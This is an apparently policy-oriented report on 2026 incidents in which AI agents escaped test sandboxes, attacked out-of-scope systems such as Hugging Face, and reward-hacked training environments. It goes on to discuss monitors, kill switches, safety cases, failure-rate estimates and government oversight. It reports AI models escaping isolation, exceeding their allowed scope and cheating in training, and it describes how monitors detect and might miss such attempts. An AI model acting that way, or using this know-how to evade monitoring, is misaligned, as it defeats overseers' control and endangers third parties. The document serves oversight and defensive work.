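Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because nothing else would make us trust it more. His argument is strong for the new lattice methods, because most organisations haven't adopted them yet and a weakness found now is much easier to correct than one found in ten years.

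OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. The Free Press Journal reports that he warned a breakthrough could "melt the internet" and that OpenAI moved its remaining work on the subject to a "need to know" basis. OpenAI has not confirmed the message, and it apparently restricted the research without ending it.

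The restriction makes sense for open-ended research by staff who have no plan for handling a dangerous answer. A code-breaking method may fit in a few pages, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that thieves might steal one from an AI company. But the restriction doesn't bind anyone else. As the two PHP teams showed, separate groups with good models can find the same weakness, and the next group might publish or sell it. A small team with a plan for disclosure seems better than unrestricted research or none at all.

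Compared with the test break-ins, the cryptography discoveries went fairly well. The companies told the government before they told the public, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used the secret discovery in an attack. Most of the visible damage came from rumour and the sudden warning.

### How often such work fails

It is tempting to work out a failure rate from the 2026 cases, but nobody has published the total number of tests. The number of failures is uncertain as well, because some may never come to light. The relationship is:

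*failure rate = known failures ÷ (number of tests × share of failures that become known)*

Suppose there were five known failures and that half of all failures become known, making ten in total. The failure rate would be 1 per cent if companies had run 1,000 tests, and 0.01 per cent if they had run 100,000. The known cases are compatible with either rate, but any single test would warrant much more concern at the higher one.

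It also isn't obvious what to count. The Hugging Face attack could be counted as one failed evaluation or as 700 failures among 1,200 agents (58 per cent). The higher figure is misleading because the agents were exchanging messages, so one agent's idea could spread to hundreds of others. But counting the attack as a single failure doesn't show how many agents took part.

AISI at least reports the total number of runs, 122, so a rate can be estimated. If the 19 unsanctioned actions happened in 19 different runs, about 16 per cent of the runs included one. With so few runs, the true rate for tests like these could plausibly be from 10 to 23 per cent, assuming the runs were independent. These are rates of unsanctioned actions, and the rate of real harm should be much lower wherever isolation works.

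Four leading developers had incidents within a year, so the cases can't be blamed on one careless company. The incidents happened in tests run by the developers' own staff and by an outside firm, and the failures were of several kinds. Even a low failure rate per test wouldn't be very reassuring, because companies can easily run a great many tests. At one serious failure in 10,000 tests, 100,000 tests would produce about ten.

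To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 goes wrong, a company would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. It would then have to repeat the testing for the next model, because one model's good record doesn't show that another will be as reliable. In AISI's simulations, for example, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

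## Safeguards for dangerous work

Suppose a power company wants to know whether an AI could break into the software that controls its substation switches. It hires a security firm, which proposes turning off a frontier model's misuse safeguards and having it write working exploits for that software. This project would have the same dangers as the real tests that went wrong in summer 2026. The model could reach a system outside the test, or somebody could steal an exploit that works on every grid with the same software.

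A careful firm would need safeguards from the day it makes the proposal until it has deleted the last exploit. Many of the safeguards below come from rules that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted after the break-ins.

### Whether to run the test at all

Before anyone switches off a safeguard, someone outside the project team should ask what the power company will do differently with the result. If the company has already decided to replace the software and disconnect it in the meantime, the exploits would add a danger without changing any decision.

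If the result does matter, the firm should look for a safer way to get it. It could first have the model search for flaws without writing exploits. Say the model finds 40, and engineers can judge from the code how serious 35 of them are. The firm then needs at most five exploits instead of 40, and has far fewer to protect. It could also start with an older model. If that model can break in, the firm doesn't need a stronger one to show that the software is vulnerable.

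The firm then writes down which copy of the software the model may attack, what it may do there and when the test ends. The owner of each system it may attack has to agree. The power company can consent to attacks on its own copy, but not on the software maker's update servers, which a resourceful model might use as a way in.

Prompts also need to state the limits of the work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt. It asks them to write instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". In the July incidents, Claude had been told that it had no internet access when it did, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real. In one case, the made-up target had the same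 name as a real website. Anthropic also asks testers to confirm beforehand that a task is possible, because agents often look for workarounds when it isn't.

Written limits only help if the model respects them, and the evidence on whether models do is conflicting. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a trap, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, that let a model attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Yet in AISI's simulations, a pre-release version of Astra attacked targets outside its task far more often than Sol did. Given these results, the security firm should assume that its model will sometimes ignore instructions.

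### Containing the model and its exploits

The firm runs the test in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that holds a copy of the control software but has no connection to actual switches. Anthropic's default for cyber tests is a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and it wants testers to verify this before every evaluation. It also wants them to have the model look for ways out before the real test, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar exercise that runs continuously, in which teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from.

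For the power company, isolation also means removing real passwords from the copy. This makes the test less realistic and could hide a weakness that depends on those passwords. The tradeoff is still reasonable when the target controls an electricity supply, because the company can check its passwords without using an AI attacker.

If the developer runs the model, the firm never has the weights and mainly has to protect its account. If the firm runs an open-weight model, the original weights are already public, but the firm has to guard any version it has trained further for this work. Developers have much more to protect. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to its weights, and that its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default.

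Wherever the model runs, only a few named people should be able to open the exploits, through a system that records each use. Full logs of the test need the same protection because they include the exploits the model wrote. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them. That helps investigators if something goes wrong, but it makes the dangerous parts hard to delete. The firm could lock the records for a fixed period and then destroy them.

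### Who can approve the test and who can stop it

The firm should check the background of everyone who can use the unrestricted model or open the exploits. No one should be able to both approve a risky step and carry it out. For example, requiring a second person's approval before an exploit leaves the sandbox protects against dishonest employees and mistakes made in a hurry.

OpenAI has proposed a strong version of this for its own training runs. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on guidelines OpenAI published in September, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each run, and any of them could veto it. The managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. This goes further than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which safety advisers make recommendations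 that the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests also giving vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power to object isn't concentrated at one level of management. In the imagined project, the power company should have a veto too, because its customers would lose their electricity.

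While the test runs, somebody has to watch it and be able to stop it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system the company added in November. Each research job needs Control Room's permission to get output from a model, and the output ends within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room breaks down, every request is refused.

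A stop could therefore take about an hour, nearly all of it spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do. That would be fast enough to interrupt an attack as long as those on Zero Energy, but much too slow to prevent a single command from opening a switch. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that Control Room cuts off the model, but the program that was using the model may carry on, and so might an exploit that the program had already launched. The power company's testers therefore also need to be able to disconnect the test network.

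Anthropic built a faster monitor after the July incidents. When the monitor's classifier detects an attempt to escape or an unexpected internet connection, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But it can only block what it detects, and people who see many false alarms may start to ignore real ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers.

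The firm should decide in advance when to stop a test, since people find it hard to abandon one that is nearly finished. It might stop if the model goes beyond its scope, if anyone finds an unexpected connection or if the monitor fails. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a run would also pause automatically when nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. Mowshowitz wants developers to count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when the safeguards block it. He's right, at least for a project like this one, because a model that fails to escape may find a gap next time. After a stop, someone outside the project team should decide whether to restart.

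### Notice and closure

If the model reaches a real system, the firm should tell the owner within hours, even if it doesn't yet know exactly what happened. The owner may need to change passwords or disconnect machines immediately. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only after the victim had gone public. A firm can warn the owner sooner only if it reviews its records quickly and already knows whom to call. For this project, its contacts would include the grid operator, the software maker and the national cybersecurity agency.

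Other power companies probably use the same software, so the firm should report any flaw privately to the maker, even after a test that goes perfectly. It should plan for this even when it isn't looking for new flaws. When OpenAI tested how well Astra could exploit 20 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the model discovered and used two unknown ones. OpenAI then began disclosing them to the maintainers.

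The firm should keep an exploit only as long as someone needs it to check the repair. It should then delete the exploit and any backups, close the unrestricted account, and give the power company a list of what it destroyed. Nobody can prove that no copy survives, which is another reason to write as few exploits as possible.

### How several safeguards can fail together

Isolation, written limits and monitoring give the project three barriers between the model and a real grid. Assume each one fails 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is:

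*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent*

Now add a shared cause that defeats all three barriers at once 5 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, they fail independently as before. The chance that all three fail becomes:

*0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.051, or about 5.1 per cent*

That is about 50 times as high. If the 10 per cent already includes the shared cause, the total barely changes, to about 5.0 per cent. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would hardly help, because the total can't fall below 5 per cent. Halving the chance of the shared cause would bring the total down to about 2.6 per cent. So once a project has a few barriers, it will usually gain more by looking for weaknesses they share than by adding another.

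These percentages are invented, but Anthropic's July incidents show how a shared cause can weaken several safeguards at once. The outside testers' environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, which removed the isolation and made the model's instructions false. The belief that the test was sealed presumably also made live monitoring seem less necessary. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

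In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the company is designing systems in which "multiple independent controls" would all have to fail before a catastrophe. The hard part is making those controls independent. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If one model writes the sandbox's code, checks it and monitors the run, a single blind spot could defeat all three controls.

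Shared causes can also be ordinary. One administrator's password might control both the network and the monitor, or a deadline might make people rush every check. For each barrier, the security firm could write down who set it up, which computers it depends on and what it assumes, then look for answers that repeat.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is an argument that all the barriers together are good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They come from industries where accidents can kill many people. For example, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a British public inquiry recommended that offshore operators prepare them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI developers,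 who should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

The main claim for the power company's project would be that the test won't harm any real system. Three smaller claims would support it: the model can't reach a real system, staff would notice if it tried, and they could stop it in time. Each needs evidence, such as results from the escape tests and a timed practice stop. A reviewer then looks for flaws in the argument. This process is better than a checklist because a firm can tick "sandbox" and "monitor" without noticing that both depend on the same server.

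OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted they could be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

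Mowshowitz thought carrying out the whole list would be "miles ahead" of current practice but still wouldn't make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is also wary of arguments based on lists of risks, which tend to omit risks nobody has thought of. The guidelines partly address this by having people write dissents that describe how a run might fail.

The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, but by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A test like the power company's would need one if OpenAI ran it. Writing a full safety case for each job would take a lot of work, so many jobs presumably share one or have a short one. The quality of these cases matters more than their number, and outsiders have had little chance to judge it.

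### What Anthropic and OpenAI stopped

Both companies halted some of their work in 2026, for fairly short periods:

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
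| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |

OpenAI paused an internal model before the company traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff saw the model, which could work for long periods, fail in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

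In April, Anthropic had also stopped all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Some rewarded cheating. To see what such flaws could do, researchers trained a model on 80 of the faulty environments. They then tested it in simulations, where another AI generated the result of every action so that the model never touched a real system. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models did nothing as serious. The experiment suggests that careful training is itself a safeguard, though Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating in training was the only cause of the July incidents.

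Both companies already had protections that would have helped, but hadn't applied them to all of their dangerous tests. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic spent much of the spring strengthening its security, but says that this work didn't cover evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. Testers had good reason to switch off the misuse safeguards, but the tests then needed stronger isolation and closer monitoring than ordinary use. Some tests instead had less of this protection than ordinary use does.

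The 11-day pause followed a failure on 20 September, after OpenAI's first round of repairs. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a model in training got limited internet access through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that OpenAI cut the models off from the internet when training resumed. In November OpenAI said it now considers this the responsible way to train frontier models.

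The incident reflects poorly on OpenAI's isolation but fairly well on its monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also ran its new monitoring on the records of the Hugging Face attack. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The September result is more convincing than this replay, because OpenAI already knew how the replayed attack had happened.

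InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, says Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. Anthropic said it made the decision independently of any security incidents.

### What outsiders have verified

Most of the evidence for these changes comes from the companies. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and published its findings, so outsiders have examined the attack more closely than the changes. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* noted that Anthropic was still planning a METR review when it restarted its outside tests. CIOL reports that OpenAI has released no independent test of Control Room and no figures on how often staff have used it to stop a job.

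Government testers had checked some of Anthropic's safeguards before the 2026 incidents. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, that work materially improved the company's systems. But checking a model's filters provides little information about a test in which people have deliberately switched those filters off.

According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, four outside assessors signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November. Their reports aren't out yet. Until they are, it's reasonable to believe that the pauses happened, since companies have little reason to invent an expensive delay. It's much less certain that the new barriers would hold against the next model.

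### How much to keep secret

Bengio's proposal to classify research on countermeasures conflicts with security experts' long-standing preference for openness. In the nineteenth century the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A defender can change a stolen key quickly, but can't easily replace a whole system whose design has leaked. Openness also lets outside experts find many of the mistakes that a system's designers overlook.

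Secrecy that protects a company from attackers can also protect it from criticism. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that Anthropic withheld its model, which prevented experts from checking its claims. She also complains that the company gave no false-alarm rate and no comparison with existing security tools. Anthropic's Glasswing figures answer her complaint about false alarms, but not the one about existing tools.

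For the power company's project, the security firm should keep the exploits and unrepaired flaws secret. It has no good security reason to hide the rules of the test, how many times the model left its scope, or how long staff took to stop it. Other testers could learn a lot from those facts, which are of very little use to attackers.

The monitor is the hard case. Bengio's argument is strong here, because a model with an exact description of what triggers a detection rule could avoid triggering it. A detailed description on the internet might even end up in the training data of the models it monitors. But a secret rule can still be a bad one, and the developer's own staff may not see what it misses. Confidential review by outside experts seems the best compromise, provided they can publish their conclusions, including unfavourable ones. Developers should publish more about the rule once they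 have replaced it.

### Lessons from biosafety and nuclear power

Biologists use four *biosafety levels* to match their precautions to the danger of the work. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. At level 4, scientists wear sealed suits or use sealed cabinets to handle deadly viruses such as Ebola. In the United States, laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must also register with the government and accept inspections, and their staff undergo federal background checks.

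OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also grades models. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. But biologists usually know which microbe they are about to handle, whereas developers have to test a model to find out what it can do. OpenAI had already begun training Astra when it decided on 7 August that the model might be Critical. A safer rule would be to treat each new frontier model as one level more dangerous than the last until tests show otherwise.

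The company also does its own assessments. InfoCom reports that on 1 December OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. They left open who would enforce this and what role governments would play. They suggested basing the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published.

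Nuclear regulators don't leave such judgements to the operator. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant and can order a plant to shut down. The international scale for nuclear events also includes cases where a safety barrier weakened but no radiation escaped. AI developers could treat a blocked escape the same way, as Mowshowitz recommends.

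The comparison has limits, because each new model may behave differently from the last, whereas reactors of one design behave much the same for decades. Inspectors also can't count copies of a model's weights the way they can weigh and count nuclear fuel. An inspector of dangerous AI work would have to spend more time on people, records and working controls. At the security firm, for example, an inspector could arrive unannounced, have someone trigger a harmless breach of the test's limits and time how long the staff take to stop the run.

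## Companies' part under government oversight

None of the arrangements the US government made in 2026 provides for inspectors who arrive unannounced to measure how long an emergency stop takes. Such inspectors would need an organization to employ them and a legal right to enter the building.

The three main ways to organise dangerous defensive work are for companies to do it alone, for companies to do it under public supervision, or for independent non-profit laboratories to do it in the public interest. People outside the project need the power to see the work, approve it, stop it, learn of accidents and get compensation for anyone it harms. Hugging Face, for example, had no say over the OpenAI test that broke into its systems.

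### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio wants independent laboratories to develop defensive AI because he thinks companies have a conflict of interest. Their investors expect sales to grow, so a company may give up some safety to make a more profitable product. It also has a reason to hide important discoveries from competitors, which slows down everyone else working on defence.

He also worries that whoever controls the best defensive AI could use it for other purposes. Safety rules may make this worse, because if only a few licensed laboratories are allowed to work on the most dangerous systems, the people running them gain a great deal of power.

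Relying on one leading laboratory would also create a single point of failure. If its system went rogue, nobody else would have one strong enough to resist it. Relying on one leading country carries the same risk, since the democracy with the best AI might not remain a democracy.

Bengio proposes that several democracies host non-profit laboratories whose only mission is to defend humanity against rogue AI. Governments would provide most of the money and agree on the funding conditions together, because a government that paid alone might demand military or political favours in return. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards and might pool computing power and some of the money. It would also work with a global body, linked to an institution such as the United Nations, so that countries outside the network could use some of the safety methods.

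Events in 2026 give his argument about companies some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both protected some of their own tests less well than the products they sold. Either a conflict of interest or carelessness could explain that. Both companies shared more than he expected in one respect, by giving outside defenders early use of their models. But they set the terms and did not share their methods for building those models.

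The main objection to the network is cost, since even one frontier-scale model would take far more money than Bengio's own LawZero had raised by April 2026. The network would also take time to set up, because many governments would have to agree on money, secrecy and limits on military use. Sharing discoveries among laboratories also gives thieves more places to steal them from.

It is also unclear who could order one of these laboratories to stop, and even a non-profit can become too attached to its own project. Bengio wants the laboratories to be independent of any government and subject to strong checks by several countries, but he left the details open.

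Existing organizations already do parts of what Bengio's network would do. AISI tests models for the British government, METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, and IBBIS decides who may see hazardous data about proteins. None of them had to train a frontier model to do this, so public-interest bodies can do a lot of useful work for much less than the network would cost, as long as companies give them access.

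### What companies can do that others can't

The companies already have the models, the computing power and most of the people who know how to run them. A public laboratory would have to hire from the same small group of specialists, probably for lower pay. Only the developer of a closed model can change its filters, read its full records or shut it down within seconds. Companies that own widely used software can also fix it without asking permission.

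Companies did some things well on their own in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI halted risky work, and AI companies warned the US government about their cryptography discoveries before the public heard of them. A government would have taken longer to set up anything like Project Glasswing.

But this all depended on what the companies chose to do. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that carries on, and the managers who decide when to restart have a financial interest in the decision. Outsiders usually hear about an accident only after the company has noticed it, investigated it and decided what to publish. Leaving these choices to companies is a poor arrangement for work that can harm people who never agreed to take part.

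### What the US government has set up

American oversight grew quickly in 2026, but only one of the main federal measures forced an AI developer to do anything:

| Measure | Date | What it does | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | From August 2024 | Let the government test models | No company has to sign one |
| Executive order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Sets up early government access to some models | No |
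| Export directive to Anthropic | 12 June 2026 | Required a licence before foreigners could use two models | Yes |
| Gold Eagle | 14 July 2026 | Coordinates reports and repairs of software flaws | No |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Promises internal controls, audits and board oversight | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Charter adopted 15 October 2026 | Reviews policy for 120 days | No new rules so far |

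The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI can tell a developer about a weakness, but it can't block the model's release.

The order of 2 June gave the leading role to a different agency. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process works like this:

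1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models count as *covered frontier models*, after consulting other officials.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
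4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer. If the partners then had a model to themselves for two months, the public would get it about three months after the government did. The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The length of the review was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order, according to Fortune (2026).

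The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the order makes an intelligence agency the judge of commercial products. Because the benchmark is classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. The firm also expects that companies could come to feel they have to accept the voluntary terms.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a company that declines to take part may be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts or wants to become a trusted partner. A small developer with no government customers would have much less to lose.

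### Whether the June framework is in use

The Trump administration had finished its framework for testing AI models by the beginning of August and planned to discuss it with companies that week, but an official gave no details of its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra for review under the framework and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that nobody has to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place.

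There is reasonable evidence that the framework is in use, but almost none that it is effective. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. To finish by then, a full 30-day review would have had to start within days of the framework's completion, so the government either moved very fast, began the review informally or took less than 30 days. Nobody outside the process can tell whether the review changed anything about the model or its release.

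The framework's text was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic facts that remained unknown, including which models the framework covers and who may read it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. This is a serious gap because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and its developer would benefit most from knowing the threshold beforehand.

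In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable but argues that the government can publish the threshold for review without revealing its tests. Export rules did this for decades, for instance by stating the encryption key length that brought a product under control. Hacking skill is harder to reduce to one number, and a developer might tune a model to score just below a published limit. The government could still publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the deadline for a decision and a way to appeal.

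### The directive to Anthropic

Ten days after the voluntary order, the government used a compulsory power. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the letter that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic on 12 June. Under it, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company said it couldn't separate users by nationality at such short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

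On 26 June, the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the rule for Mythos 5. De Mooy says the whole shutdown lasted 19 days.

The two sides describe the danger quite differently. According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, another US company had told officials that researchers could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's models and use their full ability to find flaws and write exploits. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* quotes Anthropic's reply that officials had described only a narrow method, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Defenders make that request every day, but a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so the government's concern may still have been reasonable. Outsiders can't tell who was right without seeing the evidence.

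The directive's legal basis is uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department may not already have had it. One Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive cancelled.

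The directive showed that the government could stop a product within hours, whatever the courts might decide later. It was also indiscriminate, because organisations that wanted Mythos 5 for defence lost access along with everybody else. Export law is also poorly suited to the accidents of that summer, because it controls which foreigners can use a technology, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's own test.

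### Gold Eagle

The June order also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched as Gold Eagle. A White House official told reporters that it would keep people from duplicating work on the same flaws, and that a team of industry and government engineers would decide which ones to fix first (Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. At the launch, the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

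The first working part of Gold Eagle is modest and sensible. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes it as software that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates before they reach CISA's existing disclosure system.

Removing duplicate reports could leave much more time for repairs. The invented team had time for only 100 repairs after reading 10,000 reports. If Gold Eagle removed 4,000 of those reports as duplicates, the team would save 2,000 hours of reading, enough for 200 more repairs. The benefit would be small if few reports were duplicates.

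In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts say that the government promised too much but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first. Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate before sharing information. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might later demand it, and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) adds that the main legal protections for sharing were authorised only until 30 September 2026. Before a company handed over a list of unrepaired flaws, its lawyers would want to know that Congress had renewed those protections.

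### The September accord and its deadlines

The accord is more relevant to what went wrong in the summer, because it covers how companies control their models as well as what they release. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that it has four layers of oversight and that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

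On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce a process for internal controls, including controls to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.
- **By 31 January 2027**, the companies will have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review whether it is keeping to the accord.

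The companies agreed to hire auditors but only aim to hold the board meetings. The dates are also in an awkward order, since an auditor may start work a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit against. A board committee that meets in January may have little to review. A company can sign a contract with an auditor in four weeks, but that is too little time for the auditor to examine a frontier developer properly.

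Auditors may also lack independence from the companies they audit. Financial auditing has long had this problem, because companies pay the firms that check their accounts. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress required an independent committee of a company's board to hire the auditor, restricted the other services auditors could sell to the same client, and set up a public body to inspect audit firms. The accord gives board committees a role, but nothing announced on 3 December provides for inspecting the auditors.

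A group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is handling the next stage. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should deal with AI. The group asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, and it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

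The force also plans a system through which laboratories would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. Its leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They announced no penalty, so it is unclear what a company would risk by reporting late.

### Rules that bind

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which, as Levi and colleagues explain, places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with significant penalties for breaking them. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and, if necessary, restrict it or have it withdrawn from the European market. Providers of the models that pose the greatest risks must also report serious incidents. These powers are substantial, but withdrawing a model from sale in Europe would do little about a test on a sealed network in California.

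Some American states have their own laws. California requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and Illinois has passed a law on audits. Britain and the United States both rely on voluntary access, but Levi and colleagues regard AISI's role in testing as better established than the American framework.

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally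 have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model.

That would fill one gap in the June order, which defines covered models only by their cyber capabilities. Another gap would remain, because the review comes before deployment and the worst accidents of 2026 happened during tests.

### What the companies propose

The leading developers now say they want more oversight. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, it proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

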